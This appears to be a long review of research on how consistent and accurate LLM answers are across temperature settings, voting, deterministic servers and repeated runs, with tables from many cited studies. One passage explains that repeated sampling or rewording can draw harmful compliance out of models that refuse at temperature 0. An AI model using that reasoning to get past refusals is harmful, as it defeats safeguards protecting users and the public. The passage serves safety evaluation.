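Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, compared text and meaning directly. They took 500 pairs of a question and a document, and ran each pair 50 times at temperature 0. They then grouped the 50 outputs twice, first by exact text and then by meaning, as assessed by a judge model. Their score is the share of runs in the largest group. These are four of the nine combinations of model and question set:

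| Model and question set | Most common text | Most common meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qasper | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Qasper | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, NL_DEV | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 99% | 99.8% |

Across all nine, between 1% and 7% of runs differed from the most common text. The paper describes the outputs as equivalent more than 99% of the time, but its own figures for how often the meaning matched range from 97% to 99.8%.

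The four rows also differ in the share of departures that kept the usual meaning. For GPT-4o on Qasper, 7% of runs departed from the usual text but only 1% from the usual meaning, so about six in seven departures were rewordings. For Gemini 2 Flash on NL_DEV, the figures were 4% and 3%, so the judge found a change of meaning in most departures. Gaps this small need caution, because the judge models were right only about 94% of the time in a separate test on 2,000 labelled sentence pairs.

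The October study by Faghih and colleagues includes a larger test on mathematics. The team ran four model configurations twice on 6,596 wordings of 902 GSM8K problems, with greedy decoding and identical settings. The text differed between the two runs, but few answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

| Model | Answers that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.2% |
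| Qwen-3 8B with reasoning | 1.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.3% |

Each of these problems has one correct number, so two correct replies must agree on the final answer, however differently they explain it. Two wrong replies could still give different numbers, so the true rate of changed answers may be slightly higher. The changes went in both directions about equally often, and accuracy did not shift systematically.

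### When neither property is perfect

It is tempting to treat nearly identical text as nearly as good as identical text, but the size of a change in wording is a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Suppose a patient asks when to stop taking aspirin before surgery, and in one run the model answers, "Stop aspirin seven days before the operation." A second run could give any of these invented answers:

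| Wording | Meaning | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | Same | Stop aspirin 7 days before the operation. |
| Almost the same | Opposite | Start aspirin seven days before the operation. |
| Very different | Same | Your last tablet should be a week before surgery. |
| Very different | Opposite | There is no need to interrupt your tablets at all. |

The answer in the second row keeps six of the seven original words but reverses the advice. The answer in the third row keeps only the word "before" but gives the same advice. Dalla Pria and colleagues mention both mixed cases when explaining why they compared the meaning of answers instead of the words.

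Text agreement sets a minimum for agreement in meaning. If all the replies were identical for 86% of questions, they must also have agreed in meaning on at least 86%. On the remaining 14%, the differences might all be as minor as a comma or as serious as a reversed recommendation. When text agreement is 0%, the minimum is also 0%, so the rate gives no information about agreement in meaning.

Text agreement and answer agreement are poor guides to each other. In tests by Atil and colleagues with examples in the prompt, answer agreement ranged from 7% to 95.2% when text agreement was 0%. On their navigation task, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B both gave ten matching answers to about 96% of the questions, but GPT-3.5's text matched on 46% of questions and Llama-3-8B's on 86%.

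The task strongly affects how often a change in the text also changes the conclusion. GSM8K problems have a definite solution, so a model can word its reasoning differently and still arrive at the same number. The outcome of a legal dispute often depends on how much weight each side's argument is given, so a different line of reasoning can easily lead to the opposite verdict.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. Three models then reasoned through each case step by step and named the party that should win. Each model did this 20 times per case at temperature 0, with the other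 available settings also chosen to limit randomness.

| Model | Cases in which the winner changed at least once in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the GSM8K rerun, because 20 runs offer many more chances to disagree than two. The models are old, and the researchers chose cases that had divided the judges, so ordinary legal questions would probably produce fewer reversals. But the reversals changed the substance of the answer, since the same client should win according to one run and lose according to another.

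A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case, the models upheld a restriction on commercial speech in some runs and ruled against it in others, depending on whether they found that it went further than necessary. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers would have no sign that another run might reach the opposite conclusion.

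The difficulty of a case explained only part of the instability. If the three models had been unstable on unrelated sets of cases, about 11.5 of the 500 cases would have been unstable for all three, but the actual number was 24. Most of the unstable cases were therefore unstable for only one or two models, so a lawyer couldn't identify them by judging which cases look hard or by using a list compiled with another model.

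## What temperature does to the meaning and accuracy of answers

The models in the legal test reversed their verdicts even at temperature 0, which switches off deliberate randomness. Most models contradict themselves more often at higher temperatures, which is the main argument for a low setting. The evidence that a low setting also makes answers more accurate is much weaker.

### Steadier answers at low temperature

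Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge read 29 questions, each with two good answers, and picked the better one. It did this 50 times per question at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at 0. The flip rate here is the share of trials that went against the judge's most common verdict on the same question:

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
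|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

A judge looks slightly steadier over a short series of trials than over a long one. A judge that decided by tossing a fair coin would have an expected flip rate of 38% over 10 trials and 44% over 50. But this effect is too small to explain most of the drop.

At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan attributes this to the provider's servers, but the order of the two answers also varied at random between trials and may have caused some of the changes.

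Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar pattern in how models respond to harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 such requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model then labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The flip rate in this study is the share of requests whose label changed at least once in the five runs, so it isn't comparable with the rates for the two judges:

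| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five greedy runs, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them.

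For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a single run's label matched the majority label of the five runs at the same temperature. The two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the majority includes the run being tested. They also measure only the model's agreement with itself, so a harmful request that Llama fulfilled in all five runs would count as perfect agreement. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1 (3.0% of replies), but Larsen suspects that replies at that setting were less coherent rather than safer.

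Temperature's effect on labelling tasks depends heavily on the model. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had models classify the release notes of app updates and, in a second study, customers' product reviews. They ran each model three times per temperature and measured how consistent its labels were. Mistral Large's consistency rate fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 on the app updates, and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the reviews. GPT-4.1's rate on the app updates barely changed, going from 0.970 to 0.968 with a small rise in between.

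Nowak and colleagues also compared the labels with those of human experts, using the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. These are GPT-4.1's results on the app updates:

| Temperature | F1 score | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.657 | 0.970 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.979 |
| 1.5 | 0.650 | 0.968 |

The differences in F1 are small and don't follow a steady trend. Higher temperatures did not improve accuracy for the models in these tests, and at 2.0 the outputs often strayed so far from the required format that the team had to exclude them. For a task like this, a low temperature makes labels easier to repeat with no visible loss of accuracy. Nowak and colleagues recommend 0.5 or less. Within that range, GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher F1 score at 0 and a slightly higher consistency rate at 0.5, so its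 results don't show which setting is better.

### The most likely word and the most likely meaning

Greedy decoding compares the probabilities of individual tokens, but different tokens can begin answers with the same meaning. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to lower a patient's dose before surgery. For the first token of its reply, the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "No", 0.35 to "Yes" and 0.25 to "Reduce", as in "Reduce it to 5 mg". "Yes" and "Reduce" both begin answers in favor of lowering the dose.

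Greedy decoding picks "No" every time, although replies that mean yes have 60% of the total probability. If the server's output is exactly reproducible, the doctor could ask 1,000 times and get "No" each time, without learning that the model assigns more probability to yes.

The temperature formula gives the probabilities at settings between 1 and 0:

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "Reduce" | Total meaning yes |
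|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the temperature can change the ranking of the meanings, even though it never changes the ranking of the tokens. In this example, "yes" is the more likely meaning above a temperature of about 0.38, and "no" is more likely below it. Lowering the temperature favors "no" because the probability of "yes" is split between two words.

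The 60% in the example is how likely the model is to write "yes". It doesn't show that "yes" is right, because a wrong answer can be the more likely one. The first word also doesn't always settle the meaning of a reply, since "Yes" may be followed by "but only if her blood pressure is stable".

Telling the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" might move most of the probability of "Reduce" to "Yes", and greedy decoding would then give the more likely meaning. The system at the hospital in New Taipei City has a similar safeguard, because it must choose one of three risk ratings. Restricting the answers works less well for a model that reasons at length first. Many chains of reasoning can lead to each rating, and greedy decoding follows only one chain. If that chain ends in "low" while most others end in "moderate", a fixed list of labels doesn't help.

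### Voting over several answers

Majority voting estimates the most likely meaning directly. A program samples several replies at a temperature above 0, groups them by final answer or meaning, and returns the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency when each reply contains a chain of reasoning.

In the dose example at temperature 1, each sampled reply has a 60% chance of meaning yes. Joshi and colleagues calculate that the majority of nine replies would then mean yes about 73% of the time. With 101 replies, it would be about 98%. The program has to count replies by meaning, because if it counted first words, "No" would again be the most likely winner.

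Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to win, so if that answer is wrong, a large vote will almost always be wrong. If each reply had a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong replies gave the same answer, a vote of nine replies would be right about 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

Voting made the judges in Yagubyan's experiment more consistent at temperature 1. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time on average, and the majority of 11 verdicts matched it 95% of the time. But on the 15 questions where verdicts varied most, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%. These figures again measure agreement with the judge's own majority, and a vote of 11 costs 11 times as much as one verdict.

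A single greedy verdict takes far less compute than a vote over sampled verdicts, and for GPT-4o-mini it was also very consistent. However, a consistent verdict may still differ from the one that would win the vote, and checking this requires sampling.

### How temperature affects a single question

Temperature can change the chance of success on almost every question while the average score stays level. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this effect on individual questions. They gave four fairly small models coding problems, mathematics problems, and multiple-choice questions about what one character believes about another's beliefs. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

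Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. In one, the greedy answer is right, so the success rate starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises. In the other, the greedy answer is wrong, so the success rate starts at 0%, climbs to a peak at some positive temperature and then falls. If the server adds no variation of its own, the rate at temperature 0 can only be 0% or 100%, because greedy decoding produces a single answer. (The lowest temperature in the experiment was 0.075, so the values at 0 come from this reasoning rather than from measurement.)

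For many questions that the model got wrong with greedy decoding, accuracy peaked at a temperature very close to 0. Orly and colleagues describe these as mostly easy questions, on which a little randomness is enough for the model to avoid its mistake.

Losses on some questions and gains on others can cancel out in an average. Suppose greedy decoding gets 70 of 100 questions right. At temperature 0.7, the model might answer each of those 70 correctly 90% of the time and each of the other 30 correctly 20% of the time. The expected score is 63 + 6 = 69, only one point lower, although the success rate has changed on all 100 questions. This may partly explain why Nowak and colleagues saw so little change in accuracy.

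For the 30 questions with a wrong greedy answer, the two settings differ much more if the user can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer, as a programmer can by running tests. If each sampled attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts include at least one correct answer about 89% of the time, while ten greedy attempts on a deterministic server all return the same wrong answer.

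No single temperature is best for every question. Suppose a model answers one question best at 0.3 and another at 1.0, and a user has ten attempts for each but doesn't know which question is which. The user could make five attempts at each temperature, or all ten at a compromise such as 0.6. Splitting the attempts gives each question only five at its best temperature. Orly and colleagues show that when success rates are low, splitting works better only if the success rate at the compromise temperature is less than half the rate at the best one.

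The temperatures that suit questions of similar difficulty mostly overlap enough for a single compromise temperature to do well. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Its lead was much smaller when the team chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts. The largest of the four models has only 20 billion parameters, so the best settings for a leading current model could be quite different.

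### Lowering the temperature to make a test less noisy

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises evaluators against setting the temperature to 0 just to stop scores from varying slightly between runs, unless they want to study the model at that temperature.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool. A score can then vary for two reasons. Another sample might contain harder questions, and the model might answer the same question differently next time. With n questions, the two sources add up:

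`variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n`

Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the second term by K. It does nothing to the first.

Suppose a model takes a true/false test, answering each question with a single token. Let x be its chance of answering a question correctly at temperature 1, and assume x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of x between questions is 1/12. The variance within one question is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Averaging two answers per question reduces the total to 1/6, and averaging four reduces it to 1/8. With very many answers, it approaches 1/12.

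At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if x is above 1/2 and always incorrectly if x is below it, so the variance within each question disappears. But half of the questions now score 1 and the other half score 0, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 5 percentage points at temperature 0, however often the evaluator repeats the test. At temperature 1, many repeats would reduce it to about 2.9 points.

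Miller's second example shows that the score itself can move. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1. The average score at temperature 1 is 2/3. Three quarters of the questions have an x above 1/2, so at temperature 0 the average score is 3/4. The variance between questions rises from 1/27 to 3/16, about five times as much. (The paper gives the probability behind the second figure as 1/4, but its own average of 3/4 shows that this is a slip, and the variance is the same either way.)

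In this case a single run is a little less noisy at temperature 0, with a total variance of 0.19 compared with 0.22 at temperature 1. But the evaluator would report about 75% accuracy for a system whose users run it at temperature 1 and get correct answers 67% of the time.

The argument depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the hospital will run its system at temperature 0, 75% is the correct figure and a test at temperature 1 would be misleading. If only these questions matter, the variance between questions is irrelevant, so one greedy run on a deterministic server gives the exact score. Miller's objection applies to the common case in which the test questions represent a wider range of questions.

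When the answer is a single token, a better way to remove the noise is to use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. In the first example, this cuts the variance to 1/12 without drawing any samples. It doesn't work for models that write out their reasoning first, so Miller recommends repeated sampling for them. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes such calculations routine. When its developers reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

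### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab, which wrote the batch-invariant kernels, treats varying output at temperature 0 as a fault that engineers can and should fix. *Stochastic CHAOS*, a reply by Joshi and colleagues, argues that a language model is a probability distribution over possible replies, and that insisting on one fixed reply per prompt hides most of what the model can do, including the harm it can do. The paper makes four arguments based on experiments, mostly with older models.

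The first concerns rewording. The researchers took four established language tests, with tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and made paraphrased, lightly edited and deliberately confusing versions of the items. Seventeen models answered each item once with greedy decoding and ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with a majority vote over the ten. The researchers then divided the average accuracy on the altered items by the accuracy on the originals. For GPT-4o, this ratio was between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding and between 0.87 and 0.93 with voting. The ratio was also higher with voting for most other models, with a few exceptions such as Vicuna-7B on judging the sentiment of sentences.

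This compares one answer with ten, so it can't separate the effect of temperature from the effect of voting. The ratio is also an awkward measure because it rises if accuracy on the original items falls.

The second argument is that greedy decoding hides abilities that models have. On a test of recognising sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English, most of the open models scored 8 to 22 points lower with one greedy answer than with a vote among 16 sampled answers. The strongest model, LLaMA-3 70B, gained less from voting, about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. Gains were largest when a model's sampled labels varied moderately, which is plausible because voting can't help a model that always gives the same label or guesses evenly among the labels. But one of the paper's main charts is labelled a "placeholder", so the exact figures may be unreliable.

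In a related experiment, models summarised news articles under instructions about length, content and style. The share of summaries that met every requirement rose from 48% with greedy decoding to 64% with eight samples for LLaMA-3, and from 49% to 68% for Mixtral-8×22B. These gains of 16 and 19 points don't match the paper's statement elsewhere that the largest gains were 10 to 13 points. A program chose the best of the eight samples using the same scores that determined whether a summary passed, and one of those scores relied on a human-written reference summary. An ordinary user has no such reference, so much of the gain may come from using the grading scores to choose the summary.

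The third argument is about reasoning. Joshi and colleagues compared one greedy chain of reasoning with 16 sampled ones on two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of yes/no questions:

| Model | Greedy answer correct | At least one of 16 correct | Greedy mistakes with a correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62% | 73% | 26% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 64% | 72% | 21% |

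The team concludes that the models often "know" a solution that greedy decoding misses. But getting at least one of 16 answers right is very easy on a yes/no question, since tossing a coin for each answer would achieve it 99.998% of the time. And a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 16 to believe.

The numbers in the table are also hard to reconcile. DeepSeek-R1-Distill got 33% of the problems wrong with greedy decoding. If sampling corrected 31% of those mistakes, the gain should be about 10 points, but the table gives 15. An uneven spread of mistakes over the three sets could explain the difference, but the paper's caption labels the values "simulated", so the table is better read as an illustration of the argument than as a measurement.

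The fourth argument, about safety, needs little more than arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent attempts is:

`1 − (1 − q)^k`

If each sampled reply has a 2% chance of being harmful (q = 0.02), a user who generates 32 replies to the same prompt has a 48% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. A test that uses only greedy decoding would not detect this risk if the greedy reply is a refusal.

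Larsen's results support this. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and harmful request, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. For half of those 454, the expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant reply was two or fewer. Temperature 0 limits attacks that rely on repeating a request, because most repeats return the same refusal. It doesn't stop an attacker from rewording the request, and Joshi and colleagues point out that an attack that works once on a deterministic system will work every time.

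### A deterministic server can still sample

Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the same thing as deterministic inference, but these are separate choices. A server whose arithmetic doesn't change between runs can also pick tokens at random, using a seed:

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling with a recorded seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | usually similar answers, but rounding can change the text | the same random numbers, but rounding can change the text |
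| Deterministic server | the same text every time | the same text for the same seed, and varied texts across seeds |

An evaluator with a deterministic server could draw 16 replies using seeds 1 to 16, take a vote and publish the seeds. Anyone with the same system could reproduce all 16 replies exactly. This works only if the serving software handles seeds correctly, and SGLang's deterministic mode did not always do so in Xin and colleagues' tests.

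All the experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS* could run on such a server with no loss of variety, so they are not evidence against batch-invariant kernels. They are evidence against judging a model by one greedy answer, and the safety argument is especially strong. The remaining dispute is whether exact repetition should be the default even though it slows the service.

Server noise is also a poor substitute for sampling. In the dose example, the logit of "No" is only 0.13 above that of "Yes", so a rounding difference could sometimes put "Yes" first. "Reduce" is 0.47 below "No" and would hardly ever come first. How often "Yes" appeared would depend on the server's traffic and arithmetic, so a doctor couldn't reliably use its frequency among greedy answers to estimate the 35% probability that the model assigns to it.

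Users of many current models can't set the temperature, so they can't use greedy decoding. Each answer they get is one sample from the model's distribution, and the main way to learn how much the answers vary is to ask again.

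## Why a stable answer can still be wrong, and what reliability requires

Deployment reliability is how dependably a system gives acceptable results over the inputs and conditions it encounters in use. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A claim that a language model is reliable therefore means little until someone specifies the task, the range of inputs, the period and how much error is tolerable.

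Whether a system counts as reliable can depend on which error the requirement limits. If the hospital in New Taipei City had required that at most 5% of patients with a low rating fall ill after surgery, its system would have narrowly passed in the test on 600 patients, with 4.8%. If the hospital had instead required that at most 10% of the patients who fall ill have a low rating, the system would have failed by a wide margin, because 27 of the 49 who fell ill (55%) had one. Either result would need a new test before it could be applied to children, to another hospital or to the model that replaces GPT-4o.

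### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

The traditional definition is hard to apply to AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will get, and that its software and data keep changing. Even "failure" is ambiguous, because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. The team, based at Princeton University, therefore doesn't calculate a probability of failure. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total:

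| Dimension | Question | What the team scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | success or failure, types of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | calibration, ranking of successes above failures, a score combining both |
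| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | rule violations, their severity |

The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

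These scores are deliberately separate from accuracy. For example, the measure of outcome consistency for one task is:

`consistency = (2p − 1)²`

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36. (An early version of the paper gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the team has since corrected this.)

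Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current figures. These are three of the 15 agents:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The agent in the bottom row fails five tasks out of six, yet its outcomes are almost as consistent as those of the most accurate agent in the table. Its overall score of 0.69 averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so it isn't the probability that the agent will complete a task. A buyer would also need the accuracy figure and the safety score. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

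How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### The argument for temperature 0

The belief that temperature 0 makes a system reliable rests on three premises:

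1. At temperature 0, a model returns the same text every time.
2. The same text means the same answer wherever it matters.
3. A steady answer is a dependable one.

The first premise fails because rounding on a busy server can change the output, and because many current models don't accept temperature 0. The second holds only when the exact same prompt is repeated, because rewording a question can change the answer.

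Engineers could in principle solve both problems. With batch-invariant kernels and a model that was unaffected by rewording, every user would get the same answer to the same question. The argument would then depend entirely on the third premise.

When a question has one right answer, a system that is always right must give consistent answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a paper on agents that divide planning and acting between two roles, describes this relationship as asymmetric: two correct reports of the same facts must agree, but two reports that agree may share an error.

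### Stable and wrong

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested the third premise on a task with a known answer. Three models received a table from an experiment comparing gene activity under two conditions. For each gene, the table gave an adjusted significance value, which researchers use to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among the genes they select. The models had to pick genes by applying a threshold to these values or by ranking. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and compared the chosen genes with a reference list from DESeq2, a standard statistical program.

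The score is the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no genes.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes with an FDR up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All genes with an FDR between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

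On the last task, each model chose exactly the same genes in all ten runs, and the other tasks were nearly as stable. If GPT-5.2's list and the reference both had 20 genes, a score of 0.14 means they shared about five. A biologist who repeated the request to check the answer would have got the same wrong genes, about 15 of them, each time.

Claude's scores of 0 are harder to interpret, because an empty list also scores 0 and it is surprising that such a capable model failed even the simple threshold. In another task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, so it may never have received the table in readable form. Riasat doesn't report such a fault, but if there was one, ten matching runs didn't reveal it. The study used a single dataset, so it shows that a perfectly stable answer can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

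*Wrong and More Confident*, the graduate economics exam, separates stability from correctness on a much larger scale. Each of its 60 problems has one verified answer and a second version with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that doesn't change the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, which produced 45,402 graded responses. The requests specified temperature 0, although some models ignore that setting.

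| Version | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| With red herring | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Original, explanation requested | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| With red herring, explanation requested | 49.1% | 0.869 |

The consistency score is 1 if all five answers match and falls by 0.2 each time the answer changes, so an average of 0.87 means about two changes in every three sets of five answers. The red herring lowered accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points but left average consistency almost unchanged, so someone checking only whether the answers repeated would have missed the drop.

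The average hides a small difference between types of model. With the red herring, consistency fell by 0.015 in models that reason by default and rose by about 0.017 in models with no reasoning mode, while both groups lost a similar amount of accuracy. The author concludes that models without reasoning tend to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models tend to vary their answers. This conclusion is tentative because only five models had no reasoning mode.

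The title's claim about confidence has even weaker support. The models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average. That difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.071), and a difficulty rating is only an indirect measure of confidence. There is better evidence that the ratings are a poor warning of when a red herring will cause errors. The red herring lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest, compared with 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because models never solved many of the hardest problems in any version, so a red herring could not lower their accuracy on those.

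Increasing a model's stability can even make it repeat the same wrong answer more often. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, compressed a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by removing about a third of its parameters and retraining it to imitate a larger one. They asked each question in ten wordings with greedy decoding and measured the share of replies that gave the most common answer. When asked about the largest planet, the original model named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and its most common answer made up 20% of replies. The compressed model's share was 60%, because it replied "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten wordings.

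Flouro and Chadwick work for SparseTech, which is developing the compression method commercially and has a patent pending. Their results are mixed. In one test, average agreement rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. In another, it rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on arithmetic and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. The planet example is an exception, since most of the factual questions became less stable. They define "hallucination" as instability across wordings, so the six answers about the sun don't count as hallucinations. They do warn against optimising stability without checking accuracy.

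### Why repeated errors can do more harm

Suppose a bank's model has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound loan application, and 1,000 applicants have identical profiles. If the errors are scattered, each application is a separate draw and the bank wrongly rejects about 50 people. If the errors are systematic, the model treats all 1,000 alike, with a 95% chance of rejecting none and a 5% chance of rejecting all of them. The average is 50 either way, but only systematic errors create a realistic risk that everyone is rejected. The systematic model would also pass a regulator's check that looked only at whether identical customers got identical decisions.

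Repeating the request helps only with scattered errors. If each run were independently wrong on 5% of applications, two runs would disagree on 9.5% of them, which would alert the bank, and a majority vote of three runs would be wrong on only 0.7%. If the errors were systematic, with every run wrong on the same 5% of applications, the runs would never disagree and the vote would still be wrong on that 5%.

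Suppose a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. If the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the chosen answer will almost certainly be wrong. But if its mistakes are split evenly among six wrong answers, each appears about 10% of the time, and the chosen answer will almost certainly be right.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide in two Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a chain of reasoning on the same weights. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. This makes voting less useful on hard problems, but the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell with reasoning,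 from 37% to 14%. For mathematics, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

Voting can also lower a score. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the majority answer from three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5. The three runs often misread a video in the same way, such as by counting one person twice across two shots.

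### How common stable errors are

In finance, at least, most errors by strong models are stable. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, many of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants for each type of change. Of the 2,014 wrong results, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

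The two models also tended to fail on the same items. Both were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they shared, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only about 45. Those 282 items work out to roughly two-thirds of each model's errors.

An earlier study, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found much less overlap. It counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. Only 9.6% of such errors by Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-70B. The two studies used different definitions and questions, and two models' errors are more likely to coincide on a multiple-choice exam. Asking a second model may therefore catch many stable errors on some tasks and few on others.

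Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. Semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning, did not help detect these errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its detection score was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

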